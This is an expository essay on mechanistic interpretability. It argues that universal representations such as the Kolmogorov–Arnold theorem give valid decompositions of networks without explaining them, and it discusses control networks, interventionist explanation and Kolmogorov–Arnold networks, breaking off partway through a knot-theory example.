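# Universal decomposition theorems and why a valid decomposition need not be an explanation

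## What does it mean to decompose a network, and to explain it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or codes for the words of a sentence, which passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a grid of numbers called weights, adds some constants, and applies a simple rule to every result. In a ReLU network, a common kind, the rule keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody designs the resulting procedure, so people who want to know how a network does its job have to work it out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this by examining the network's internals.

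Most work in the field begins with a decomposition, which rewrites a function, a set of activations or a set of weights as simpler parts plus a rule for combining them. The Kolmogorov–Arnold, universal approximation, Taylor and Fourier theorems each provide decompositions for a very large class of functions, and together they cover almost anything a neural network can compute. But a decomposition that exists for every function does not show how a particular network gets its answers.

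### Function, activations, weights

The input-output function specifies only which output the network produces for each input. Activations are the numbers that the units inside compute, and they change with the input. Weights stay fixed once training ends. We can decompose all three, and the results support different kinds of claim.

A decomposition of the function concerns only behaviour. To decompose activations, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For the weights, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into a sum of matrices, each the product of two vectors. They object that activation methods fit new functions of a different form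 from the network's own, which makes it hard to trace the resulting account back to the weights that do the computing. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) treats the two approaches as complementary because activations hold the information, weights implement the mechanisms, and an account of the computation needs both.

### Existing, building, using

A decomposition is valid if its parts recombine to the original, exactly or within a stated error. This is a weak requirement. For example, any weight matrix W can be written as A + (W − A), where A is a matrix of the same size filled with random numbers. The two parts sum exactly to W, but splitting it this way explains nothing about the network. A list of activations or a function can be split in the same way.

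Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require more than a correct sum. As few components as possible should matter on any given input, every subset that includes those components should reproduce the output, and each component should be simple. They consider components that meet all these requirements strong candidates for the network's real mechanisms, though they note in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

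A representation theorem shows that every function in some class has a decomposition of a given form, either exact or approximate. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, compares a theorem of each kind. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem gives an exact formula for every continuous function on the unit cube, while the universal approximation theorem gives a network that approximates the function to within any chosen positive error.

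A proof that a decomposition exists need not show how to construct it. Ismailov describes a result by Maiorov and Pinkus, who proved that with a certain activation function (the rule each unit applies), 9d + 3 hidden units are enough to approximate any continuous function of d variables as closely as desired. They gave no feasible way to compute that activation function. Later work provided an algorithm for building a different one, which needs only 3d + 2 units. Neither result has any bearing on what happens inside a network trained for a task.

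Whether a network uses the parts is a separate empirical question. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that an observer can read out of a system from information that the system's later stages use. They note that experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise. They also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If deleting a component changes the output, the component matters, but several accounts of what it does may still fit.

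### The majority of three bits

A very small function shows how far apart these things can come. Three people vote yes or no, and the majority wins. One can write this rule as a table of eight rows, or as "at least two are on". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, it is also the polynomial

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃

and with +1 for yes and −1 for no, it is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2.

| Votes | Number on | Majority | Polynomial for 0/1 | Polynomial for ±1 |
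| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0 | no | 0 − 0 = 0 | (−3 + 1)/2 = −1 |
| 001 | 1 | no | 0 − 0 = 0 | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 |
| 010 | 1 | no | 0 − 0 = 0 | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 |
| 100 | 1 | no | 0 − 0 = 0 | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 |
| 011 | 2 | yes | 1 − 0 = 1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| 101 | 2 | yes | 1 − 0 = 1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| 110 | 2 | yes | 1 − 0 = 1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| 111 | 3 | yes | 3 − 2 = 1 | (3 − 1)/2 = 1 |

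All four descriptions are exact. In *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2012) derives the ±1 polynomial from the table. For each row, he writes a small polynomial that gives the right answer on that row and zero on the other seven, then adds the eight polynomials and simplifies. This method works for any function of any number of bits, and it doesn't require looking inside a device that computes the function.

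Each polynomial is also unique, given the coding of the bits and the rule that no variable appears squared. O'Donnell proves this for ±1, and *Exact versus Approximate Representations of Boolean Functions in the De Morgan Basis* (2025) states the counterpart for 0/1, where the coefficients of a yes-or-no function are always whole numbers. Uniqueness doesn't show that a polynomial reflects the function's real structure, because whether majority "depends on pairs" of votes depends on how yes and no are coded. The 0/1 polynomial gives weight to pairs but not to single votes, while the ±1 polynomial gives single votes weight ½ and pairs none.

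Now consider networks. Write t for the total x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with votes coded as 0 and 1. Each of these three ReLU networks computes majority correctly on all eight inputs:

| Network | Hidden units | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | ReLU(t − 1), ReLU(t − 2) | ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2) |
| Row lookup | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1), ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), ReLU(t − 2) | the sum of all four |
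| Products | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1), ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1), ReLU(t − 2) | the three pair units added up, minus 2 × ReLU(t − 2) |

The counting network adds up the votes. The row-lookup network has one unit for each row of the table where the answer is yes. In the products network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both votes are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it equals x₁x₂, and the network computes the 0/1 polynomial term by term. All three networks compute the same function, so someone who knew only the function could not tell which network was computing it.

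Trained networks have the same problem, even when we can inspect their internals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. They then ran each possible sub-network (circuit) on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the units as logic gates that agreed with the units' activations, and found about 536 on average.

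### Why an always-available form is uninformative

Suppose a theorem shows that every function in some class has a decomposition of form D. Then any network that computes a function in that class has such a decomposition, and it would still have one if it had learned a different algorithm for the same task, a different task, or nothing at all. Because the probability of finding a decomposition of form D is 1 under each of these hypotheses, finding one doesn't change the odds between them and is not evidence about anything inside the network.

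Although the decomposition has the same form for every function, its coefficients differ between functions such as majority and XOR. These coefficients specify the function, but no better than the eight-row table does. The three networks above all have the same 0/1 polynomial. Decompositions of activations or weights are more informative because their values depend on the network's interior, but the fact that the parts add up is as uninformative there as it was for the random matrix A.

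We can learn something about a network when its decomposition has a property that the decompositions of some other networks lack. For example, writing a function of n bits as a polynomial can take up to 2ⁿ terms, so a function of thirty bits that needs only five is unusual.

### Control networks

In practice, an explanatory method can be tested on a control network, which is known to lack the mechanism in question and often has random weights. The method should fail on this network. If it explains the control equally well, its success on the trained network is not evidence of the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time identified regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to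 human emotion.

The paper's experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property off a network's activations. The researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using each layer of BERT, a language model, and each layer of 100 copies of BERT with fresh random weights. They counted how many of the random copies did at least as well as the real model, added one, and divided by 101 to get a p-value. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies, although those on the later layers were starting to do better. When the researchers tested for parts of speech instead of sentiment, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

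SAEs have similar problems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A separate language model described what each dictionary direction responded to, and a test scored how well the description identified the text that activated that direction. In many settings, trained and random networks scored about the same, especially among the larger models. They did differ on a cruder measure, the range of words each direction responded to. In the random networks, the directions mostly responded to one word or a handful of words at every depth, while in the trained networks they became less tied to single words in later layers.

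It isn't always clear how to interpret a failed control. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still computes something, since it preserves or even amplifies the structure of its input text, and an SAE may be describing that computation quite faithfully. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that randomising only the upper layers of an image classifier leaves some statistics of its activations nearly unchanged, so a sound method could correctly give similar explanations before and after.

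A random control is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. It can show that a method has picked up something the network learned, but not which of several algorithms the network learned. Identifying the algorithm requires other controls (partly trained copies, or copies with a single block re-randomised) or a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation.

### What an explanation has to do

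One such idea is the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out in detail. On this account, an explanation of an outcome gives the actual values of its causes and a relationship between causes and effect that still holds when someone intervenes on the causes. Together, these let one correctly work out how the outcome would have differed if the causes had taken other values. Woodward calls these what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a long charged wire because it also gives the field for a wire bent into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, since repainting the wire would not change the field.

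This standard distinguishes the three majority networks. All of them contain the unit ReLU(t − 2), which is active only when every vote is yes. If we set that unit to zero and input 111, the counting network outputs 2, the row-lookup network outputs 0, and the products network outputs 3. Someone who took the 0/1 polynomial as the explanation of all three would drop the term −2x₁x₂x₃ and predict 3, which is correct only for the products network.

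Woodward's account also implies that wider scope does not by itself make an explanation deeper. A law that combined Galileo's law of falling bodies with Boyle's law of gases would cover more systems than either does alone. But it would explain the pressure of a particular gas no more deeply than Boyle's law does, because it would answer no further questions about that pressure. By the same reasoning, a representation theorem is no more explanatory for having the widest scope of all.

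This is one account among several. On mechanistic accounts, an explanation describes the parts of a system and how their organised activity produces the outcome, and more relevant detail generally makes it better. Michael Strevens's kairetic account instead removes every causal detail that makes no difference to whether the outcome occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics of Woodward object that his test always favours the lowest level of description, because finer detail answers more what-if questions. For a neural network, the best explanation would then be the full list of weights, which is hard to accept. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that interpretability researchers mostly want causal, mechanistic explanations that evidence could refute, and that the best explanation depends partly on who wants it and for what.

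If validity is not enough to make a decomposition an explanation, the decomposition must meet some further condition, and there are six main candidates. The parts might have to be smooth, so that small changes in their inputs never produce large changes in their outputs. The decomposition as a whole might need a short description, counting every numerical value in it, or it might need only a few terms. It might have to come out the same each time somebody computes it. The parts might have to respond to intervention as the network does. And a person might have to be able to follow the decomposition. Even a trivial decomposition can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, the random split W = A + (W − A) has only two terms, but it changes completely with each new draw of A.

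## Why is the exact Kolmogorov–Arnold formula unreadable?

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem shows that any continuous function of several variables can be built from functions of one variable and addition. Anyone can plot these one-variable functions as curves, but in practice nobody can interpret them, because most don't depend on the original function and the rest contain its values in scrambled order.

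### The formula

Take a continuous function f of n variables, x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 and 1. Continuous means that f has no jumps. For n of two or more, the theorem guarantees that

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Φ₁(s₁) + Φ₂(s₂) + … + Φ₂ₙ₊₁(s₂ₙ₊₁)

where each s is a sum with one term for each variable:

sₖ = ψₖ₁(x₁) + ψₖ₂(x₂) + … + ψₖₙ(xₙ)

Mathematicians call the ψs inner functions and the Φs outer functions. Each is a continuous function of a single variable. With two variables, x and y, there are five outer functions and ten inner ones:

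f(x, y) = Φ₁(ψ₁₁(x) + ψ₁₂(y)) + … + Φ₅(ψ₅₁(x) + ψ₅₂(y))

For n variables, the formula has 2n + 1 outer functions and n(2n + 1) inner ones, or 231 curves for ten variables. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) gives this count and notes that the theorem doesn't single out one set of curves. Later refinements need far fewer curves. In *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, Schmidt-Hieber (2020) quotes a version with only one inner and one outer curve, which uses shifted and rescaled copies of the inner curve.

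One set of inner functions works for every continuous f of n variables. Only the outer functions depend on f.

For some functions we can write a readable formula of the same shape by hand. For example,

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

uses x, y and −y as inner functions and a squared number over four as the outer function, once with a plus sign and once with a minus. Anyone can follow this, but it works because the sums x + y and x − y happen to suit multiplication. The theorem's inner functions have to suit every continuous function at once.

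### Hilbert's thirteenth problem

The theorem came out of a question about solving seventh-degree equations. Dzhenzher (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Stability for Discontinuous Functions*, traces the question back to 1836, when Hamilton showed that any such equation reduces to x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0. The solution is then a function of three numbers, a, b and c. David Hilbert asked whether one could build this function from functions of only two variables, and he expected the answer to be no.

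Hilbert allowed any continuous functions as building blocks, and with that much freedom his guess was wrong. In 1956 and 1957 Vladimir Arnold showed that functions of two variables are enough to build any continuous function of three, and Andrey Kolmogorov showed that functions of one variable are enough when combined with addition. Dzhenzher and Freedman (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold stability*, suggest that Hilbert underestimated how badly continuous functions can confound arguments about dimension. A single number has infinitely many digits, so it can hold the digits of several numbers.

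### How the proof works

The proof is easiest to follow with two variables. Actor and Knepley (2017) retell Kolmogorov's original argument in *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem*, and Dzhenzher and Freedman give a shorter modern one.

The construction starts by cutting the line from 0 to 1 into many short intervals with narrow gaps between them. Doing this for both x and y covers the square with small blocks separated by streets, a layout Arnold called a town. The construction uses five towns, each shifted a little so that their gaps don't line up. Any value of x falls into a gap in at most one town, and so does any value of y. Every point of the square therefore lies inside a block in at least three of the five towns.

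Next, give every block an address. In each town, let the inner function φ be a staircase that is flat on each interval, and give each flat step its own rational height. Then compute

φ(x) + √2 · φ(y)

for each block. Because √2 is irrational, two different pairs of rational heights never produce the same total, so no two blocks share an address. In Kolmogorov's version the steps are not quite flat. Each block lands in its own short interval instead of on a single number, and the intervals don't overlap.

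The outer function gives each block's address one third of f's value at a chosen point inside the block, and it is linear between addresses. At any point of the square, at least three towns each contribute about a third of f, and three of these contributions add up to about f. The other two towns may contribute values unrelated to f, but each contributes at most a third of the largest value of |f|, so the error is at most about two thirds of that largest value.

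This match is poor, but it reduces the error, and one can reduce it further by subtracting the approximation from f and approximating the remainder in the same way with finer towns. In Actor and Knepley's account, each round multiplies the bound on the error by (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), which is 5/6 for two variables. After 26 rounds the error is below one per cent of the largest value of |f|. The corrections shrink fast enough that their infinite sum is a continuous function, and the match becomes exact.

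The number 2n + 1 comes from the same counting argument. Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, explains that each of a point's n coordinates might fall into a gap in a different town, so up to n towns can fail to cover the point. With 2n + 1 towns, at least n + 1 still cover it, so the correct contributions outnumber the bad ones.

The inner functions must provide addresses for the towns at every scale at once. Kůrková compares them to the Devil's staircase, a classical curve that climbs through infinitely many flat steps. Kolmogorov repeatedly replaced each step with smaller steps, and the limit is a function that always rises and has a fractal graph.

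### An address code that ignores the function

Schmidt-Hieber shows how little the inner functions have to do with f by dropping the requirement that they be continuous. A single outer function is then enough, and alternating the decimal digits of x and y gives each point its address. For example, the point (0.27, 0.85) gets the address 0.2875. This address is the sum of a function of x and a function of y, as the theorem requires, because 0.2875 = 0.2070 + 0.0805. Since x and y can be recovered from the address, for any function f there is an outer function g that maps the address to f's value at that point.

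Here are four points with their addresses, and the values that g must take if f is x + y or xy:

| Point | Address | g for x + y | g for xy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.27, 0.85) | 0.2875 | 1.12 | 0.2295 |
| (0.28, 0.85) | 0.2885 | 1.13 | 0.2380 |
| (0.49, 0.99) | 0.4999 | 1.48 | 0.4851 |
| (0.50, 0.00) | 0.5000 | 0.50 | 0 |

The address column is the same for both functions, as it would be for a weather model or a chess evaluation with two inputs. So someone who studied only the inner functions could not tell addition from multiplication. As Schmidt-Hieber says, all the information about f is in g, and g is a lookup table in the form of a curve.

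The table is also badly ordered, because neighboring addresses can belong to distant points. The last two addresses differ by 0.0001 but belong to points on opposite edges of the square, so g for addition drops from 1.48 to 0.50 between them, though addition itself has no such drop. Schmidt-Hieber proves that with binary digits, g also jumps at every address whose binary expansion terminates, even when f returns its input unchanged.

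Kolmogorov's continuous version avoids the jumps by using several overlapping families of small cubes, but its inner functions are still the same for every target function, so the outer function g must carry all the information about the target. Freedman (2024), in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, writes that the inner map "does not try to learn anything" and only prepares for finding g.

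### How smooth can the curves be?

The simplest gentler replacement for the staircase inner functions gives each point the address x + √2 · y, which is not always unique. Any two different points with rational coordinates get different addresses, but Actor and Knepley point out that (½, 0) and (0, 1/(2√2)) both get the address ½, so no outer function of this sum can tell them apart.

This failure is general. Vitushkin and Henkin proved that no finite set of continuously differentiable inner sums, fixed in advance, can be used to represent every continuous f, even if the outer functions can be any continuous functions. A function is continuously differentiable if it has a slope everywhere and the slope changes without jumps. Actor and Knepley report that the functions one can represent using a fixed set of such sums are a vanishingly thin subset of the continuous functions, and that at least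 one polynomial is left out.

Counting terms shows why in the simplest case. Suppose the five inner sums for two variables have the form ax + by, with five fixed choices of a and b. The outer functions can then produce fifth-degree terms only by combining the five expressions (ax + by)⁵. But there are six independent fifth-degree terms in x and y (x⁵, x⁴y, and so on to y⁵), so the formula cannot produce every combination of them. Adding more fixed sums only moves the problem to a higher degree.

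In 1967, Boris Fridman proved that the inner functions can be Lipschitz with constant 1, meaning that the output never changes by more than the input does. Such a function can't jump or become steep, but it can have corners, and the inner functions need corners at ever finer scales. Fridman's proof left open how to compute them. Actor and Knepley gave an algorithm that splits intervals level by level while keeping every slope below 1. They hoped it would make the formula practical, since earlier inner functions were rougher and took a lot of memory and computation to store and evaluate.

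Fridman's result limits only how steep the inner functions are. They encode each input in the same way for every f, so the outer functions still have to map that code to the values of f. Schmidt-Hieber notes that these outer functions can vary wildly even when f is smooth, so less steep inner functions do little to help a reader understand f.

Exact formulas with smooth parts exist for narrower classes of functions. The formula that writes xy in terms of squares is one example. *Algebraic Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem for quantum measurement* (Dzhenzher, 2026) proves another version, for polynomials of bounded degree. It recovers any physical property of a set of unentangled quantum bits from a fixed set of local measurements and polynomials in one variable. Because the degree is bounded, one can choose enough inner sums in advance, so Vitushkin's obstruction doesn't arise.

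### Irrelevant or relevant?

Computer scientists noticed the theorem in the 1980s. In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that it could help people understand multilayer networks, since the formula is structured like a network, with the inner functions forming one layer and the outer functions the next. Girosi and Poggio (1989) replied in *Representation Properties of Networks*, which they subtitled "Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant". In *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, they also called the theorem "almost irrelevant" for networks that learn.

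Kůrková reports two objections from the 1989 paper. The first is that the inner functions are far too rough for a real network to use. The second is that the outer functions depend on f in a way that no fixed formula with adjustable parameters can capture, so training has nothing to adjust.

She answered by giving up exactness. The fractal curves are limits of ordinary staircases, so for any fixed error the construction can stop early. At each round, the proof only needs the curves to take certain values on finitely many intervals. Networks can build such staircases from sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The outer functions then become staircases too, and their step heights, which depend on f, are the kind of adjustable numbers the critics had asked for.

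This answers both objections, but the resulting networks can be enormous. Kůrková estimates nm(m + 1) units in the first hidden layer and m²(m + 1)ⁿ in the second, where m grows with the accuracy required and with how fast f varies. For five variables and m = 11, the first layer has 660 units and the second about 30 million. The first layer computes addresses in a table that the second layer stores. Kůrková notes that others had already proved that networks with fewer layers can approximate any continuous function, but defends her proof because it shows how to construct the network.

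Freedman asks whether trained networks actually work this way, whereas both sides were arguing about whether a network could. He accepts that the curves are highly irregular but thinks the proof is more instructive than the theorem. In the proof for two variables, there are five inner sums, and at almost every point at least three of them don't respond to small changes in the input. Freedman proposes looking for a similar pattern in the early layers of trained networks and comparing it with what random matrices produce. Finding it would be evidence about those networks, because a network could easily lack it.

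Some indirect evidence supports such a division of labour. Schmidt-Hieber mentions that engineers often take a network trained on one task and retrain only its last layer for another, which suggests that the earlier layers are fairly generic. But retraining every layer usually works better, so the early layers of real networks depend on the task, unlike Kolmogorov's inner functions.

### Moving the roughness around

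Schmidt-Hieber's main result is a version in which the outer function g inherits some of f's smoothness. It again alternates the digits of the inputs, this time in binary, but then doubles each digit and reads the result in base three. The resulting addresses contain only the digits 0 and 2, so they lie in the Cantor set, which has a gap between any two of its points. These gaps keep addresses apart unless they share their leading digits. Nearby addresses therefore always belong to nearby points, and g need not jump between them.

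The drawback is that the inner function is now discontinuous. With two variables, the address jumps by 7/12 as x passes ½. The smoothness g inherits from f is also weak. Suppose f never changes faster than its inputs. If the address changes by a millionth, Schmidt-Hieber's bound allows g to change by up to about 0.03 with two variables and up to about 0.84 with ten. He proves that the rate in this bound can't be improved, even for the function that returns its input unchanged.

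He then builds a deep ReLU network from this formula. One layer reads the first binary digit of x by checking whether x is at least ½, recording a 1 or a 0, subtracting the digit's contribution and doubling the remainder. The next layer repeats this for the next digit. ReLU units can approximate the check with a very steep ramp. Once the network has K digits for each of d inputs, a last hidden layer with 2ᴷᵈ + 1 units looks up the output. For two inputs and five digits, this layer has 1,025 units, enough to store a value for each cell of a 32-by-32 grid.

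We know exactly how this network works because Schmidt-Hieber designed it. But only the weights of its last hidden layer depend on f, so one could correctly reverse-engineer every earlier layer and still not know which function the network computes.

Song, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C^2-Smoothness*, take up Kůrková's suggestion and give up exactness so that all the inner and outer functions have continuous second derivatives. With N outer functions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N if f is Lipschitz, and more slowly if f is rougher.

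In their formulas, with two variables and N = 100, each inner function is almost flat on intervals of length 0.0099, where its slope stays below 0.02. In the gaps between these intervals, which are 0.0001 wide, the slope reaches about 198. The gaps cover one per cent of the line but account for about 99 per cent of the function's rise. The curve is smooth by the textbook definition, but it is still a staircase with rounded corners. The steepest slope grows with N, and Song and colleagues point out that an earlier paper was wrong to claim a limit on the slope independent of N. The outer functions are still tables. They pass smoothly through the value of f at the centre of every block, divided by N, which for N = 100 means about a million stored values.

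### What survives when someone disturbs the hidden layer?

Recent theorems address whether the formula still works after the values passed from the inner to the outer functions are disturbed. Dzhenzher and Freedman imagine an opponent who warps these values continuously and reversibly, choosing the warp from a list fixed in advance. The list may be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. For example, it could contain all stretches, rotations and shifts with rational coefficients.

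A single set of inner functions provably works for every warp on the list: for each warp and every continuous f, some outer function g recovers f exactly. But g is chosen with full knowledge of the warp. The formula can still represent f after the warp, but the original outer function, which contained all the information about f, may have to be replaced, along with any explanation it provided.

Their theorem also depends on the warp distorting each variable's contribution before the contributions are added. If the warp acts on the finished sums instead, there may be no g that works, because some warps reduce the hidden layer to x and y themselves. The output is then g₁(x) + g₂(y), which can't equal xy, because any such function has the same total over (0, 0) and (1, 1) as over (0, 1) and (1, 0), while for xy these totals are 1 and 0. Dzhenzher and Freedman also leave open whether their result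 extends to continuous families of warps, because they can't control how rough g becomes from one warp to the next.

In his paper on discontinuous functions, Dzhenzher extends the result to every function on the cube, including unbounded ones. Again g changes after the warp, and for unbounded functions the proof shows that a suitable g exists but doesn't construct it. He presents this as a guarantee of robustness for networks modelled on the theorem, because readjusting the outer layer can always compensate for the warp. But a network in use doesn't readjust its outer layer, so the theorem doesn't protect it. The extension also makes the form even less useful as an explanation, because a form available for every function rules out less than one that requires continuity.

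Only one of these results keeps g fixed. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Against Bounded Translations* (2026), Dzhenzher considers shifts of the hidden values up to a known size C. He spaces the addresses more than 2C apart and makes g constant within C of each address. g then still returns the right value at a shifted address, so neither the inner functions nor g has to change.

The match, however, is only approximate. With m outer terms, the error can be as large as n/(m − n) times the largest value of |f|, plus an amount that depends on how fast f varies within a block. For two variables and the usual five terms, the first part alone is two thirds of the largest value of |f|, the same as after one round of Kolmogorov's proof. Reducing it to a tenth takes 22 terms. Dzhenzher can't remove the error by repeating the correction, because each remainder may vary faster than the last.

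### What smoothness contributes

A limit on a curve's slope lets people reason locally. If the slope never exceeds 2, then moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.02, so someone who has checked one input knows roughly what happens nearby. They can then answer Woodward's what-if questions about small changes. They can't do this for the digit-alternating g, because they can't reliably predict its value at one address from its value at the previous one. The slope must be small for this kind of reasoning to help, and differentiability alone doesn't ensure that. Between two steps of Song and colleagues' staircase, a change of 0.0001 in the input moves the output by about 0.01, a hundred times as much.

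However, even very smooth parts may explain nothing. Any smooth function f(x, y) can be split into sin(x + y) and f − sin(x + y), which are both smooth, but this split is as arbitrary as the random split of a weight matrix.

A real mechanism also doesn't have to be smooth. A network that sorts its inputs into categories may depend on a sharp threshold. If the digit-reading network is built with threshold units, the output at each layer jumps from 0 to 1 when a number reaches ½. Requiring smooth parts would rule out the correct account of how this network works.

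## Do Kolmogorov–Arnold networks turn the theorem into explanations?

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has the same layout as the theorem's formula, with one-variable curves and sums, but training sets the shape of every curve. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the current design and argued that scientists can often read a formula off a trained network. They can do this on small problems, but how much the formula explains depends partly on whether other curves would have fitted just as well.

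### What a KAN keeps from the theorem

A KAN has a separate curve on every connection, instead of weights and a fixed rule such as ReLU, and every node adds up its inputs. Each curve is the sum of a fixed smooth function and a spline, which is a chain of short polynomial pieces (usually cubic) that join smoothly. The network's shape is written as a list of the number of nodes in each layer. A [2, 5, 1] KAN, which has the theorem's shape for two variables, has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so it has 10 + 5 = 15 curves.

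The theorem guarantees an exact match for a network of this shape, but the curves may have to be far rougher than any spline. Liu and colleagues use splines anyway, so they lose the guarantee. They also allow any number of layers and nodes, though they know of no version of the theorem for deeper networks. They show instead that if a function has an exact form with smooth enough curves, cubic splines with G pieces can approximate it with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/G⁴. They expect many functions in science to have such a form, because these functions tend to be smooth and to combine a few variables at a time.

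Extra layers can make the difference. The function

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

needs three layers of familiar curves: squares, then sines, then an exponential. With only two layers, it may have no smooth form. In a thesis by one of the KAN paper's co-authors, Wang (2026), in *Singularity Formation*, reports fitting a function of this type both ways. The two-layer KAN learned highly oscillatory curves, while the three-layer KAN learned smooth ones and had a lower error.

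A good fit can be informative when the theorem doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a KAN with two inputs, one hidden node and smooth curves closely matches a function. The function then has approximately the form g(a(x) + b(y)). If a function has exactly this form, the ratio of its slope in x to its slope in y is a function of x divided by a function of y. The function x/y meets this condition because its ratio is −y/x, but x² + xy doesn't because its ratio is 2 + y/x. So no smooth KAN of this shape computes x² + xy exactly.

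### Reading a formula off the curves

Liu and colleagues start with a KAN larger than they expect to need and simplify it in four steps.

1. During training, they add a penalty on the average size of each curve's output, and a second penalty that favours concentrating this size in a few curves. They found that the first penalty alone did not remove enough curves.
2. They delete every hidden node unless its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both have an average size above 0.01.
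3. They plot the network with its small curves faded out, and a person inspects the rest.
4. They replace curves with named functions. If a curve looks like a sine, they search for four numbers that make c·sin(ax + b) + d match it, then retrain the network with only these numbers free to change.

"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" demonstrates the procedure on data generated from exp(sin(πx) + y²). A [2, 5, 1] KAN shrinks to a network with one hidden node, and its three remaining curves look like a sine, a square and an exponential. The procedure then returns the original formula, with π given as 3.14.

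The four free numbers also make it easy to choose the wrong name. If a is small, ax + b hardly changes over the range of the data. A sine, a tangent and an exponential can then all look like nearly the same straight line, so we can't tell which name is right from a good match over that range.

### Is the formula the reason?

When Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN to multiply two numbers, pruning left two hidden nodes. The remaining curves were straight lines and parabolas, and the network was using the identity

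2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²)

One hidden node adds x and y, and its outgoing curve squares the sum. The other adds x² and y², and its outgoing curve is a straight line that negates that sum. For x = 3 and y = 4, the output is 49 − 25 = 24, twice the product.

A follow-up paper, *KAN 2.0* (2024), reports a KAN that multiplies by the identity from the previous section, (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and calls this "far from obvious" from the plot. There are infinitely many others. For any non-zero a and b,

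xy = ((ax + by)² − a²x² − b²y²) / 2ab

and each choice gives a KAN with two hidden nodes and only lines and parabolas for curves.

The right identity is a good explanation of how a particular network multiplies. If we set the second hidden node to zero and input 3 and 4, the first identity predicts an output of 24.5 and the second predicts 12.25, so an experiment can tell them apart. But the same identity can fail to explain why the data follow a product. If x is a walking time in hours and y a speed in kilometres per hour, then xy is the distance. The formula is still correct, but the hidden node that computes x + y adds hours to kilometres per hour, which has no physical meaning.

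The division example is closer to something a person might say. For positive inputs, a [2, 5, 1] KAN shrank to one hidden node and computed

x/y = exp(log x − log y)

To divide 12 by 3, it subtracts ln 3 (1.099) from ln 12 (2.485) and takes the exponential of the difference, 1.386, to get 4. People divided numbers this way for centuries, using log tables and slide rules.

A compact form can even suggest a useful concept. In special relativity, two velocities u and v (as fractions of the speed of light) combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues built a KAN for this formula by hand with five layers of curves, but a trained KAN had only two after pruning. They point out that physicists have a two-layer version, which converts each velocity to a quantity called rapidity, adds the rapidities and converts the sum back to a velocity. However, they made the connection in hindsight, and the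 pruned network had two hidden nodes, while the rapidity formula needs only one.

*KAN 2.0* makes multiplication readable by adding nodes that multiply. A KAN with these nodes learns xy using one multiplication and linear functions. The simplest formula a KAN can find therefore depends on which operations its designers include.

### The knot study

The most substantial test in the original paper comes from knot theory, which studies closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one deforms the loop. An earlier study at Google DeepMind had trained a network to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. By checking which inputs mattered most, its mathematicians arrived at a simple expression they called the slope,

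λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²)

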